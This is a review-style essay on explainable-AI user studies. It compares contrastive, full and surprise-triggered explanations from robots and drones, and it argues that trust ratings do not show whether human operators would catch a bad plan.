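Participants trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. This table gives the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

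| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(Elsewhere the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations. Both are below the medians for no explanation either way.)

The result for the drone may have another cause. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation described its task as guiding the responder. The contrastive versions avoided this mismatch because they left out the task. Some readers may have trusted the drone less because its explanation seemed wrong rather than because it was long.

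Contrastive explanations had less of an advantage on the other ratings. Participants rated seven statements about the quality of each explanation, including whether it was satisfying and had enough detail, and the ratings for contrastive and full explanations did not differ significantly in any scenario. The two also did not differ in whether people thought the level of detail was right. Participants rated their own understanding on a single item, and contrastive explanations raised that rating only in scenario 2 (p = 0.041). With six independent tests, there is about a one in four chance of at least one result like that even if there is no real difference.

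Participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In scenarios 1 and 2, those given contrastive explanations were significantly more positive than those given full ones. The gap in scenario 1 was large for an action as simple as taking ingredients from the cupboard. If "no" scored 1, "unsure" 2 and "yes" 3, at least 12 of the 35 people given the full explanation answered "no" or "unsure", compared with at most five of the 34 given the contrastive one.

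In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). This difference was not significant in the other four scenarios, and contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation in any scenario. According to the paper's discussion, full explanations also reduced trust compared with no explanation, but that difference was not significant for either machine.

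Oddly, scenarios 3 and 4 are the two in which people preferred the full explanation. People's choice between two explanations therefore did not predict how an explanation would affect them. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may lower confidence.

### The case for contrast and the case against

A contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one, and it answers the question the person asked. The study directly supports the first claim, at least when the fact and the foil diverge low in the tree, but it did not test the second, because the participants asked no questions. Winikoff chose the foils, and only the explanations in scenarios 4 and 5 stated the foil.

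The program may guess the wrong foil, and the filter may remove a reason that matters. Scenarios 3 and 4 illustrate both problems, though not by design. A proper test would explain the same action with a good foil to some people and a bad one to others.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations with 628 people. A simulated AI system advised the participants as they chose exercises for fictional characters. Some explanations compared the advice with the choice a model predicted most people would make. Others compared it with a randomly chosen alternative, or gave only the reasons for the advice.

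| Explanation | Correct answers afterwards, without help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the predicted foil than from one-sided reasons, but its advantage over the random foil was only marginally significant. Their ratings of the experience did not differ between the two foils, so a designer who relied on ratings could miss a badly chosen foil. None of the explanations made people significantly better at refusing wrong advice, partly because the study always paired wrong advice with an even worse foil, so the comparison favoured the advice.

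Winikoff's remedy is to have users name the foil themselves. In a fourth version of the exercise task, people made their own choice first, and the explanation compared that choice with the advice. They followed 59% of the wrong advice, about as much as the other participants, and felt less competent and less free to choose. Buçinca and colleagues think that criticism of a person's own answer may be especially persuasive. An operator who names a foil out of curiosity, without committing to it, might react differently.

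People also find it hard to notice that a reason is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a language model's reasoning about a moral situation, sometimes with a deliberate error. About 69% of readers reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, but only 39% did when it skipped an important step, and 16% did when the reasoning was sound. The question asked about "a factual or logical error", so some readers may have noticed the gap without counting it as an error. Moral judgements are also very different from plans. Still, a designer should not expect operators to notice what a short explanation leaves out.

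### Explaining only what surprises the user

A contrastive filter shortens each explanation, while the method Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 reduces the number of explanations. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. They expect the robot to go to the table first, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it cannot open the door with its hands full.

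For each action, the program keeps a list of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the program explains it and then adds it to the list. The explanation gives the conditions behind the current plan, including those from any larger plan it belongs to, and the steps that will change them. Here it would mention that the dishwasher is closed and that the robot will open it. The explanation comes before the action, so the user could still object.

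The method is based on a survey of 33 people, who gave 120 answers about unexpected robot actions. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. In the fitted model, the chance of wanting one was about 42% for people who were not at all surprised and 89% for those in the middle of the scale. A program that explains only surprising actions would therefore leave quite a few unsurprised users without an explanation they wanted.

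Participants also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Giving the key circumstances scored 4.38, and adding an unnecessary action lowered this to 4.06. A full list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and the high-level goal alone scored 1.59. These ratings fit the preferences in the pancake study, where people liked the filter when it removed obvious goals and disliked it when it removed the mention of the low battery.

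The two methods could work together. When the robot does not take the action the user expected, that action is a sensible guess at the foil. The program could then explain why the robot went to the dishwasher rather than to the table. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype but did not test it with people.

For an operator, the main weakness is that the program can leave a bad action unexplained because it expects that action. For example, after the program has explained once why a drone broke off to recharge, it treats that move as normal. If a faulty sensor later sends the drone to recharge with a full battery, the program gives no explanation.

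### Why ratings cannot show that an operator would catch a bad plan

The faulty sensor also shows how a higher trust rating could go with worse protection against errors. An operator who reads the full explanation from scenario 4 learns that the drone's battery is supposedly low, and can object if another display shows it full. An operator told only "I was not at the charging station" has nothing to check. Winikoff's participants never faced such a case. All six actions were sensible and the paper describes the system as trustworthy, so any increase in trust would have looked like an improvement.

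Winikoff took the question about understanding from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which reports an experiment that shows the question's limits. People judged whether plates of food were high in fat, with advice from a simulated AI system. The system explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four plates it identified as similar. The 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation rated their understanding about the same for each. They trusted the system more with the ingredient lists, and 63% preferred that version. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates.

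This difference did not appear either when people were asked to predict the system's decisions, a stricter test of understanding. In a separate experiment with 183 people, participants predicted 64% of decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it.

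A more recent experiment had a similar result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no significant difference in trust between the kinds of support shown with an AI system's predictions. Yet people recovered from 37.5% of the wrong predictions when they saw the system's probabilities, and from only 16.2% when they read explanations from a language model. The paper reports these rates without a significance test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

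The direct measure is how often people reject bad plans, but even that doesn't show what they would have done alone. An operator who accepts a bad plan may have abandoned a better one or may have been about to make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe a measure that separates these cases by recording each person's answer before they see the advice. The measure is how often people who were right at first stay right after receiving wrong advice. Nine of the 22 experiments in their review used it.

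Winikoff's fourth scenario would need only small changes for such a test. Participants would see the drone's battery display and decide whether it should recharge or guide the responder. They would then read the drone's proposal with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation, and decide again. In some trials the sensor would be wrong.
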